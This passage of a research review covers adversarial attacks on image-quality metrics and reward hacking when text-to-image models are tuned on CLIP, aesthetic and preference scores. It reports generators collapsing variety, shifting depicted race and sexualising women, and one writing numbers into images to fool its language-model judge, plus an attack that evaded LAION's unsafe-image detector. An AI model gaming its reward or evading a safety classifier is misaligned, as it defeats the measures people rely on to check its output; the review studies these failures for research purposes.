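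The repair left accuracy about the same. E-LPIPS agreed with human choices 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% and 70.1% for the two versions of LPIPS. One evaluation takes about 10% longer than with LPIPS, or 20% longer when gradients are also computed. Measuring a distance precisely requires averaging at least 300 evaluations, but training a network usually requires only one per step.

Similar random transformations had failed to protect image classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is easier to protect because an attacker has to change features throughout the network, while an attack on a classifier only has to change the final output. They don't claim a theoretical guarantee.

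### Retraining the metric on attacked images

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) cited the failures with classifiers as a reason to doubt E-LPIPS, and tried adversarial training instead. At each training step, an attack looks for the small change to one image that most damages the metric's prediction of human choices. Training then adjusts the metric's weights to reduce that damage.

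This lowered average agreement with the human comparisons that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS only slightly, from 69.8% to 69.2%. Nearly all of the loss came from traditional distortions such as noise and blur, where agreement fell from 74.6% to 70.9%. The gain in robustness was also modest. When an attacker could change each pixel value in one of the two candidate images by up to 8 levels, agreement fell to 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS.

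Later attacks were much more damaging. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed the reference image instead, which affects both distances being compared, in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. With changes of at most 4 levels, they reduced R-LPIPS from 72.8% to 7.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the attack reversed most of the metric's choices. Ordinary CLIP and DreamSim, a newer similarity metric, fell to zero.

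*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) improved the training method. An attack may make an image look slightly worse, so its original human rating may no longer be quite right. The method therefore leaves half of each training batch unattacked, as anchors. For example, if an image rated 6.0 lies between anchors rated 5.8 and 6.2, training penalises the metric only when its score for the attacked image falls outside the range of its scores for those two anchors.

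The table shows how often each version of LPIPS matched human judgments when the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. AutoAttack uses gradients, while Square Attack uses only the scores.

| Version of LPIPS | No attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 13.5% | 51.1% |
| R-LPIPS | 72.8% | 29.8% | 56.7% |
| Trained with anchors | 73.6% | 45.9% | 64.3% |

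Even the best version did slightly worse than guessing against AutoAttack. The researchers also prove a limit on the metric's error, but the proof covers only attacked images on which the training penalty is already small, so it can't rule out a stronger attack on new images.

Croce and colleagues had more success by retraining the whole CLIP image network. One method trains it to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original network gives the clean image. On NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose the more similar of two pictures, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.6% without an attack, and from zero to 74.3% under attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did when they used the same networks to classify objects. They think it improves similarity judgments because it suppresses features that carry little meaning for people. On the comparisons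 collected for LPIPS, however, the retrained network's accuracy under attack was only 19.0%.

They also ran a test much like Ding and colleagues' recovery test, changing a grey image until its embedding matched a photograph's. The result was noise with ordinary CLIP but a recognisable version of the photograph with the retrained network. This suggests that such training might also make CLIP a better target for optimisation, although they did not train an image generator on it.

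### The Moscow State University benchmark

No-reference metrics are generally easier to attack because they don't compare the image with an original. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) tested 15 of them with nine attacks. Four were versions of FGSM. Two limited the visible damage, one by hiding the changes in textured areas and the other by holding the squared error fixed. The other three created a universal pattern, which the attacker can reuse on any image.

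The researchers ran the attacks on about 12,000 images and sets of frames and on 24 videos. They rescaled every metric so that its scores before the attacks ran from 0 to 1, then converted the metrics to a common scale. The table gives the average increase in score over all attacks and the shift in the distribution of scores under an iterated version of FGSM.

| Metric | Average increase, all attacks | Shift under iterated FGSM |
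|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| VSFA | 0.90 | 2.05 |
| FPR | 2.59 | 3.34 |

Every metric could be fooled, but FPR, which is designed to reconstruct the features of the missing original, was by far the easiest to fool. Attacks raised its score by an average of more than twice the range of its normal scores. MANIQA had the smallest average increase, largely because universal patterns tended to lower its score. But it did worse than most of the other metrics against iterated FGSM, where CLIP-IQA did best.

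MANIQA and CLIP-IQA are part of the NTIRE super-resolution score, and contest teams can train on them directly. A good average over all attacks is weak evidence that a metric will hold up under such training, where the network receives a new gradient at every step.

Many of the more robust metrics crop or resize the image first. This may disturb fine patterns, but with only 15 metrics that also differ in many other ways, we can't conclude that it makes them more robust.

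MSU (2023) publishes the results online and accepts new metrics. Its latest announcement, in September 2024, added 23 metrics, including full-reference ones, and it now lists more than 40. MSU (2024) released an alpha version of a companion leaderboard for defences in June 2024.

*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind that leaderboard, compares 25 defences. Without any defence, the attacks moved scores by an average of 60% of a metric's range. Mirroring each image before scoring cut this to 10%, but the figure rose to 88% when the attacker knew about the mirroring. With random rotation, the scores moved by 11%, and by only 19% when the attacker knew about the defence, because the attacker could not know which angle to prepare for. But rotation lowered the metrics' rank correlation with human ratings on clean images from 0.75 to 0.67.

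Blurring did not help much, so the attacks can't consist only of very fine noise. The researchers concluded that no defence worked in every situation.

### Metrics with guarantees

A certified metric has a limit on how much its score can change when the image changes by less than a given amount. One way to get this limit is to restrict the network. *LipSim* (2023) uses a network whose output can never change by more than the size of the pixel change, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Another way is to score many noisy copies of an image and take the median of their scores.

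Noise also hides the defects that a quality metric has to find. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) reports that median scoring had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.66 under light noise and about zero under heavy noise. The paper's own method adds the noise to the network's features instead, which kept the correlation at 0.91. It took 33 milliseconds per image, or seven seconds with the certificate, compared with about four seconds for median scoring.

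Their method allows pixel changes up to a length of

ε = σ / s

where σ is the strength of the feature noise and s is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small change to the image. But the formula treats the network as linear around each image, so it gives an estimate and not a strict guarantee.

Certificates also cover only very small changes. In the defence tests by Gushchin and colleagues, the methods that certified a length covered changes only up to about 0.2. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 512 × 384 image by one level gives a change of length 768/255, or about 3. The certificates therefore would not cover the invisible pattern in the linear example. When Croce and colleagues attacked LipSim with changes of length 3, the accuracy of its most robust version on NIGHTS fell from 85.1% to 53.1%.

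### What an attacker needs

These attacks require much more knowledge of the metric than exploiting a coarse blind spot. A sharpening filter raises VMAF without anyone computing a gradient, and added brightness doesn't affect the GMSD score, however the image is shifted or flipped. Random transformations therefore do little against such blind spots, but they weaken a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions.

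Gradients make a large difference to these attacks, as the gap between AutoAttack and Square Attack in the *BiRQA* tests shows. But an attacker may not need the target's own gradients. *SEGA: A Transferable Signed Ensemble Gaussian Black-Box Attack* (2025) describes an attack that transfers from other models to no-reference metrics.

Attackers can also succeed when they know only part of a model. LAION's detector for unsafe images is a small classifier on top of CLIP. Croce and colleagues attacked it using only the CLIP network, with changes of up to 8 levels, and the share of unsafe images it caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. LAION's aesthetic predictor is also built on CLIP, so it may well have the same weakness.

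Although a network trained on a metric receives gradients throughout training, it has to learn changes that work across many images. The universal patterns show that such changes exist for some metrics, but it is less clear how much they matter in ordinary training. When Kettunen and colleagues trained networks to remove noise and enlarge photographs, E-LPIPS gave consistently better results than LPIPS, though the differences were mostly small. LPIPS caused serious trouble only with some network designs, where training sometimes converged to strange results. Steep gradients are also a concern in text-to-image tuning, where some methods smooth the reward.

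## What gets worse when text-to-image models are tuned on CLIP, aesthetic and preference scores?

Many different pictures can fit the same prompt, so tuning a text-to-image model on a score can cause problems that are rare in codecs. For example, the model's pictures may all start to look alike, or they may show different kinds of people than before.

### The first reports

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One run used LAION's aesthetic predictor as the reward and prompts naming 45 common animals. During training, the model's output changed from natural-looking pictures to artistic drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had scored 20,000 images.

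A drawing of a wolf still fits the prompt "wolf", but it is worse for a user who wants a photograph. The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't penalise a drawing even when the prompt asks for a photograph. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artwork, so the drawings may be close to what its raters liked.

In another run, the researchers instead rewarded images for having a large JPEG file size, and the model ended up producing fine-grained noise with no recognisable content.

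The damage was much milder with a preference scorer. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with four prompts and used the aesthetic predictor as a held-out metric. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 scored images, though they did not consider this severe. The evidence for all these effects comes from automatic scores and the researchers' own inspection of the images.

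*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 lost variety when trained on the aesthetic predictor, collapsing to one particular kind of high-scoring image. The paper describes this as a sign of deficiencies in the reward, which suggests that a better reward would solve the problem.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that the collapse follows from maximising the average reward, however good the reward is. Suppose a model can make three pictures for a prompt, with scores of 7.0, 6.9 and 6.9. If it makes them equally often, its average reward is 6.93. If it makes only the first, its average is 7.0. Maximising the average therefore means dropping the other two pictures, even if the scores are perfectly accurate and people would hardly notice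 the difference in quality. A better scorer might change which picture scores highest, but the model would still maximise its average by making only that picture, unless there was an exact tie.

The two explanations are compatible. Maximising an average explains why variety shrinks, while the scorer's flaws help explain what the remaining pictures look like.

A KL penalty weakens the pull towards a single picture. In *GARDO* (2025), He, Ye and colleagues give the ratio in which an ideally trained model with such a penalty would make two pictures A and B:

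p(A) / p(B) = [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to make pictures A and B, and β is 0.1. If A's reward is 0.1 points higher than B's, the tuned model makes A 2.7 times as often as B. If A's reward is 0.5 points higher, the tuned model makes A about 148 times as often, so B almost disappears despite the penalty.

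Published examples can make the damage look milder than it would be after longer training. Black and colleagues hand-picked the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) chose its DDPO and DRaFT examples in much the same way. This makes sense for comparing usable models, but it depends on somebody noticing the deterioration.

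### The signature of each reward

Hong and colleagues compared several rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro, which can both interpret and generate images. They trained it with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, in separate runs with four rewards:

- HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture
- an alignment judge, which is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to assess whether a picture matches its prompt
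- HPS and Grounding DINO together

They tracked eight automatic metrics during training. HPS, PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and the quality scorer DeQA mostly reflect looks or preference. Grounding DINO, the alignment judge and VQAScore measure how well the picture matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward covers both. The table shows the main changes in the single-reward runs.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
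|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic predictor | Match to the prompt | Saturated colours, vivid backgrounds |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Alignment judge | Alignment judge | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |

These signatures are easy to connect to the rewards. Strong colours raise HPS, and a large object alone against a plain background is easier for an object detector to find. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

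The HPS run was also the least stable. Its metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 steps.

PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, including the one trained on HPS. The two scorers are built and trained in much the same way, so if the HPS run had made pictures that people generally like better, PickScore should have risen too.

The researchers also found structural errors with every reward. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had extra limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with a bear's head. They concluded that none of the rewards reliably measures whether objects are put together correctly, and a small test on human-labelled image pairs supported this.

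It is less clear that training caused these errors, because the untrained model may already have made many of them. The researchers' own artefact scorer showed no meaningful improvement during any run, so the rewards failed to remove the errors. The evidence for the overall trends again comes from automatic scores, because people did not rate the tuned models' pictures.

He and colleagues measured a similar effect. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and no KL penalty, once on the accuracy of the text in its images and once on GenEval, a benchmark that checks which objects appear and their number, colours and positions.

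| Metric | Before training | Trained on text accuracy | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.60 |

The model learned the tasks, and training on GenEval even slightly improved the text in its pictures. But every aesthetic and preference score fell, and so did diversity, measured by comparing the features of pictures made for the same prompt. In the researchers' examples, the tuned model's pictures were noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ripples like the ringing that comes from optimizing images for some older metrics.

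He and colleagues did not ask people to rate these pictures either. Still, the evidence for a real loss of quality is stronger than one held-out metric would give, because the scores from four scorers with different training data all moved in the same direction and the faults were visible in the examples.

### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the loss of variety in a stronger generator, FLUX.1-dev, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They call it "preference mode collapse" when a model settles on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. They trained FLUX on HPS v2.1 with two reinforcement-learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, for 300 steps each, and measured variety with their own benchmark.

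| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.42 | 6.07 | 5.89 |
| CLIP similarity to the prompt | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.283 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Range of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
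| Spread of brightness, contrast and saturation | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Flow-GRPO raised the reward the most and reduced variety the most. The range of styles shrank by about three-quarters, and the spread of brightness, contrast and saturation by more than half. Some other scores, such as PickScore, barely changed. PickScore went from 0.240 to 0.241 with DanceGRPO and 0.239 with Flow-GRPO, so anyone who checked only that score would have missed the loss of variety.

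Most of these prompts explicitly called for variety by naming different kinds of people, styles from Baroque to Pointillism, or particular lighting. The tuned models still produced nearly identical faces, and their pictures were bright and glossy even when the prompt specified dark or black-and-white ones. The low scores for variety therefore also reflect a failure to follow the prompt.

In one example, a picture made for a prompt about minimalism looked oily and overworked. HPS scored it highly, although a person rated it poorly. When the researchers added the word "realistic" to the prompt given to HPS, the score dropped. This suggests that the original score partly reflected a general bias toward glossy pictures, whatever style the prompt requested.

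People noticed the loss of variety too. Twenty raters looked at 80 sets of pictures from five models and chose the one that best reflected the requested variety and avoided repetition. The five were FLUX, its DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO versions, and versions made with two other methods, one of them the researchers' own. Random choices would have given each model about 20% of the votes.

When raters voted on variety of tone, untuned FLUX received 26.7% of the votes, the DanceGRPO version 10.3% and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%. For variety of style, untuned FLUX received 18.2% and the Flow-GRPO version 8.6%. These votes are better evidence than another automatic score, but we can't tell from them whether someone who saw only one picture would have preferred the untuned model.

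A user may like a glossy portrait the first time and notice the repeated style only after asking for ten different people. Preference scorers learn from comparisons that don't penalise a style for appearing everywhere.

### Who appears in the pictures

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how optimising for a reward changes the people in generated pictures. They used ReNO, which keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the random noise it starts from, following the gradient of the reward for 100 steps. They applied it to SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α, all of which make a picture in one step.

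The tests for sexual content used prompts about ordinary activities, such as a woman or a man riding a bike or eating a pizza. An automatic classifier labelled each picture before and after optimisation. With PickScore as the reward, the share labelled unsafe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of bare skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, optimisation removed clothes or introduced sexualised poses, although the prompt had not changed.

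PickScore had the strongest effect of all the rewards tested. It was trained on choices made by anonymous users of a web application, who wrote their own prompts. This may have contributed to the effect, but the experiment did not test the cause.

To study race, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named only an occupation and an activity, such as a doctor working in a hospital. They first searched for noise that made the generator show a person of a particular race and gender, then optimised that noise for each reward. The table gives the percentage of the resulting pictures that a classifier labelled as showing a White person.

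| Reward | Black person at the start | Asian person at the start | Latino person at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 88.5% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7% | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Control | 10.4% | 15.0% | 33.3% |

The control reward depends only on the amount of fine detail in the picture and uses no human data. It shows how often the label changes for reasons unrelated to preference, either because optimisation alters the picture or because the classifier is unreliable. Even under the control, a third of the Latino group changed label, though that group had only 78 pictures. In every column, labels changed far more often under HPS and ImageReward than under the control. The aesthetic predictor had no clear effect.

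Of the pictures that first showed a White person, 99.1% still did after optimisation for HPS and 96.7% after optimisation for ImageReward. Raising HPS changed 86.1% of the pictures of Black people to show a White person, while lowering it changed only 23.6%. The change therefore depends on whether the score is raised or lowered, and isn't just a side effect of altering the noise.

Gender changed as well. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures labelled female became male, and with CLIP more than 26% did.

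The same bias appeared when the researchers scored sets of existing pictures, without optimising anything. The pictures in each set differed mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the text was negative, such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, the gap between scores for male and female faces tended to follow the actual share of women in the job. A scorer can learn these patterns from its data because the most common kind of picture for a prompt often looks like the most correct one.

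These measurements depend on automatic classifiers, and the race classifier uses CLIP. Optimising a score related to CLIP could therefore change the classifier's output more than it changes how the person looks. This can't easily explain the ImageReward results, though, because ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP, and the published examples show visible changes.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment adjusted noise instead of training a model. It shows which changes in a picture raise each score, but not how far fine-tuning would move a model's pictures in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found nearly identical faces after training FLUX on HPS, which suggests that fine-tuning can also narrow the range of people depicted, although they did not measure race.

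### Sparse pictures, and weak and strong generators

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scorers based on CLIP can penalise a picture for including details that the prompt doesn't mention. Someone who asks for a cat on a chair may be happy to get a detailed room with evening light, but the room and the light don't help the picture match the prompt.

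They express this with a formula from information theory. Let S be the information that the picture shares with the prompt, E the extra information in the picture, and T the information in the prompt. Then the CLIP score behaves roughly like

S / √(T · (S + E))

Suppose the prompt has 4 units of content, so T is 4. A poor picture that shares 1 unit with the prompt and has 3 unrelated units scores 1/√16, or 0.25. A plain picture that shares 3 units and has 1 extra unit scores 3/√16, or 0.75. A rich picture that shares all 4 units and has 12 extra units scores 4/√64, or 0.5, although it covers the prompt better than the plain one.

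This would explain why the same reward could help a weak generator and harm a strong one. A weak generator often leaves out things the prompt mentions, so it can raise S by adding them. A strong generator already includes nearly everything, so the easiest way left to raise the score is to remove detail. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP does not compute these quantities.

Ba and colleagues used a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones and generated new pictures from the detailed prompts with advanced models. They measured how often each scorer rated the new picture above one that people had chosen in the older Pick-a-Pic data. The rate was 52.8% for CLIP, 58.0% for ImageReward, 71.6% for HPS v2 and 75.4% for PickScore.

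The researchers assumed that the new picture was always better and did not ask people to compare the two, so some of the scorers' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgements. Even if the assumption holds, HPS and PickScore usually gave the richer picture the higher score, so the results support the argument much better for CLIP than for these preference scorers.

Another comparison gives a similar result. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo received the detailed prompts instead of the short ones, its average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326. HPS and PickScore barely changed, while the aesthetic score, which is computed without the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

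Ba and colleagues then used DRaFT to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on each scorer. Tuning on CLIP lowered the model's GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.13 and its aesthetic score from 6.29 to 5.18. Its pictures also compressed into files about 11% smaller, which is consistent with a loss of detail. The formula predicts plain but accurate pictures, whereas the tuned model could no longer reliably draw even a single requested object.

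Tuning on the preference scorers did far less damage. PickScore distorted colours and styles and lowered the GenEval score for colours from 0.80 to 0.74. It also raised the aesthetic score more than any other reward did. HPS left the overall GenEval score at 0.69 and mainly changed the tone of the pictures. ImageReward raised it to 0.70, and the researchers saw little change in the pictures.

Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts, but only to test models trained on the researchers' own rewards, so they never compared the PickScore model directly with the untuned one. The Bradley-Terry model allows an indirect estimate. One of the researchers' models beat the untuned model 70.9% of the time (odds of 2.44 to 1) and the PickScore model 61.7% of the time (1.61 to 1). Dividing the first odds by the second suggests that people would choose the PickScore model over the untuned one about 60%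 of the time, but the same calculation with another of the researchers' models gives 45%. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would prefer pictures made with or without PickScore tuning.

Ba and colleagues did not tune a weak generator for comparison. Hong and colleagues provide a partial test, because they trained Janus-Pro at both one billion and seven billion parameters. The language model GPT-4o rated the pictures for realism and consistency with the prompt.

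| Training reward | Realism, small model | Realism, large model | Consistency, small model | Consistency, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Alignment judge | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Every reward improved the small model on both measures. HPS made the large model's images less realistic and slightly less consistent, and Grounding DINO also made them less realistic. These results fit the idea that a reward helps only until the generator reaches a certain level, though two sizes of one model are a small sample and GPT-4o is another automatic judge. They also complicate the account of reward hacking in the small model, because its images got better overall by GPT-4o's ratings even though other metrics fell and the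 structural errors remained.

The amount of training probably matters as well. When Ba and colleagues tuned on HPS, the score rose only from 0.277 to 0.282, and GenEval did not change. Chen and colleagues raised HPS from 0.310 to as much as 0.367 on FLUX, and GenEval fell by more than a fifth. The two experiments used different HPS versions, generators and prompts, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a strong generator may tolerate a little tuning on a preference score and still get much worse when training continues.

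## Are multimodal language models harder to game as judges of images?

Scorers built on CLIP turn the picture and the prompt into separate lists of numbers before comparing them, which loses much of the prompt's structure. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". A multimodal language model processes the picture and the text together and can answer questions about relations, counts and small details. A picture that merely contains the right objects should therefore be less likely to get a high score. But such a model can also read words inside the picture, which creates a new way to game it.

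### How an answer becomes a score

The most direct method is to have the model write a rating, as UnifiedReward does. If the ratings are whole numbers, many images will tie.

VQAScore, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, puts the prompt into a fixed yes-or-no question. If the prompt is "The moon is over the cow", the model has to answer whether the picture shows that. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

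VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

*DEPICT* (2026), a newer scorer, still uses this question for one part of its score.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao et al., 2025) shows a vision-language model two images generated from the same prompt and asks whether one is better than the other. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes".

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a scoring head, a single layer that turns the model's internal state into a number. They trained the scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures without knowing which model made them.

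It is also possible to ask only which of two pictures is better and count how often each picture wins.

The yes-or-no method has a weakness that a small calculation makes clear. Let z be the lead of "yes" over "no" in the model's raw output. If no other answer has a noticeable probability, the score is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

| Lead of "yes" (z) | Score | Gain from raising z by 1 |
|---|---|---|
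| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Once P(yes) is close to 1, further improvement to the picture hardly changes the score. The slope of the curve is P(yes) · (1 − P(yes)), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.0025 at z = 6. A method that follows the reward's gradient, such as ReFL, therefore gets a signal about a hundred times weaker at z = 6 than at z = 0. The slope also flattens at the low end of the scale, where a very bad picture and a slightly better one both score close to zero.

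In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a group of pictures that all get exactly the same score. Flow-GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so if all the pictures for a prompt score 1.0, each ends up with zero. The alignment judge used by Hong and colleagues also takes the probability of an answer as its score, and in two of their published examples it gave 1.0 both to a clean picture and to one with artefacts.

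The raw output of a scoring head has no upper limit, so it doesn't flatten out in this way.

### Judging content, and the evidence from RewardDance

Lin and colleagues tested VQAScore on Winoground, where each item has two pictures and two captions that a scorer must match. People get the whole item right 85.5% of the time. CLIPScore's rate was 7.8%, PickScore's 6.8% and HPS v2's 4.0%, all below the 16.7% expected from guessing. VQAScore did two to five times as well as the older scorers. That is still far below human performance, but it makes it harder for an image to score well by showing the right objects, such as a horse and some grass, in the wrong relation.

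Training with such a judge can also give a generator new abilities. Black and colleagues had LLaVA, an early multimodal model, describe each picture in words, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. Before training, Stable Diffusion always failed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike". After training on many such prompts, its pictures matched them much more closely, including some prompts on which it had always failed.

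RewardDance is the main evidence that larger judges are harder to game. Wu and colleagues built reward models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters and used each to tune two generators with ReFL. People then checked whether the pictures showed the key elements of the prompts.

| Parameters in the reward model | Alignment score, FLUX.1-dev | Alignment score, Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 67.0 | 74.1 |
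| 1 billion | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models helped both generators, Seedream much more than FLUX. A reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices was a less reliable guide than its size. On held-out comparisons from its own training data, the 4-billion-parameter model predicted the human choice 65.4% of the time and the 2-billion-parameter model 69.4%, yet Seedream did better with the 4-billion-parameter model.

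Wu and colleagues base their claim that large reward models resist hacking on different evidence. They tracked how much the rewards varied within a moving window of 1,000 training iterations. By late in training, the rewards hardly varied with the two smallest reward models but still varied widely with the largest. The researchers take low variation as a sign that the generator has settled on uniform, high-scoring pictures.

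But a narrow spread can also come from the scoring formula rather than from similar pictures. If z varies between 5 and 7, the scores lie between 0.993 and 0.999. If a stricter judge gives the same pictures values of z between −1 and 1, the scores lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Conversely, a generator could draw nearly the same face for every prompt and still get widely varying rewards, because some prompts are harder to satisfy than others.

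Human raters confirmed that larger judges improved alignment with the prompt, but they did not rate artefacts or variety. The claim that larger judges resist hacking is therefore still an inference from the spread.

Ban and colleagues' results cast doubt on that inference. Their scorer is slightly larger than the largest RewardDance model, but when they trained FLUX.2-dev on it alone, its score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. The best saved version beat the untuned model in only 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 41.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. For Ideogram 4, another strong generator, the figures were 26.6% and 28.5%, although its training also included a reward for legible text. With the much smaller PickScore as the preference reward, Ideogram 4's figures were higher, at 33.4% and 40.3%.

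These verdicts come from automatic judges. The scorer also uses a separate head, which Wu and colleagues consider easier to hack than a yes-or-no answer, based on the spread of rewards in a comparison of 2-billion-parameter models. In another comparison, at 8 billion parameters, replacing the head with a yes-or-no answer raised human-rated alignment by only 0.8 points for FLUX and 0.3 for Seedream. The effect of the format therefore seems too small to explain why training on such a large scorer failed.

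### Replacing ratings with comparisons

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame much of the hacking on Flow-GRPO's rescaling, which magnifies tiny differences in score and creates what they call an illusory advantage. For example, if four pictures score 0.9970, 0.9975, 0.9975 and 0.9980, rescaling gives −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same values it would give for scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7.

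Their method, Pref-GRPO, compares every pair of pictures in a group and uses each picture's win rate as its reward. For a group of G pictures, the win rate of picture i is

wᵢ = (number of other pictures it beats) / (G − 1)

With eight pictures, one that beats five of the others gets 5/7, or 0.71. The win rates are then rescaled in the usual way.

Win rates spread the rewards out, but they don't by themselves prevent small differences from being magnified. If the judge ranks eight pictures without ties or contradictions, the rescaled rewards always run from −1.53 to 1.53, even when the pictures are nearly identical. The method does prevent one exaggerated score from dominating the group. If seven pictures score 0.5 and the eighth scores 0.9, ordinary rescaling gives the eighth 2.65, while win rates give it at most 1.53 in a strict ranking. The method may also help if, as Wang and colleagues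 argue, a judge compares similar pictures more reliably than it rates them one at a time. But it wouldn't remove a consistent bias. If the judge always favours the darker picture, the darkest one wins every comparison.

Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev in several ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked how well the pictures followed the prompts of their benchmark, UniGenBench.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
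|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.8 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward ratings | 63.6 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO win rates | 69.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

In the examples, training on HPS made the pictures oversaturated and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark, while Pref-GRPO avoided both faults. Scores from PickScore and the aesthetic predictor rose in all three cases, so neither metric revealed the faults.

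The comparisons may not explain all of the improvement, because the judge changed too. Pref-GRPO used UnifiedReward-Think, a version that reasons before it chooses, while the rating run used ordinary UnifiedReward.

### Writing the answer into the picture

The clearest new exploit appeared in one of the first experiments with a language-model judge. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge. The generator learned to write something like the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

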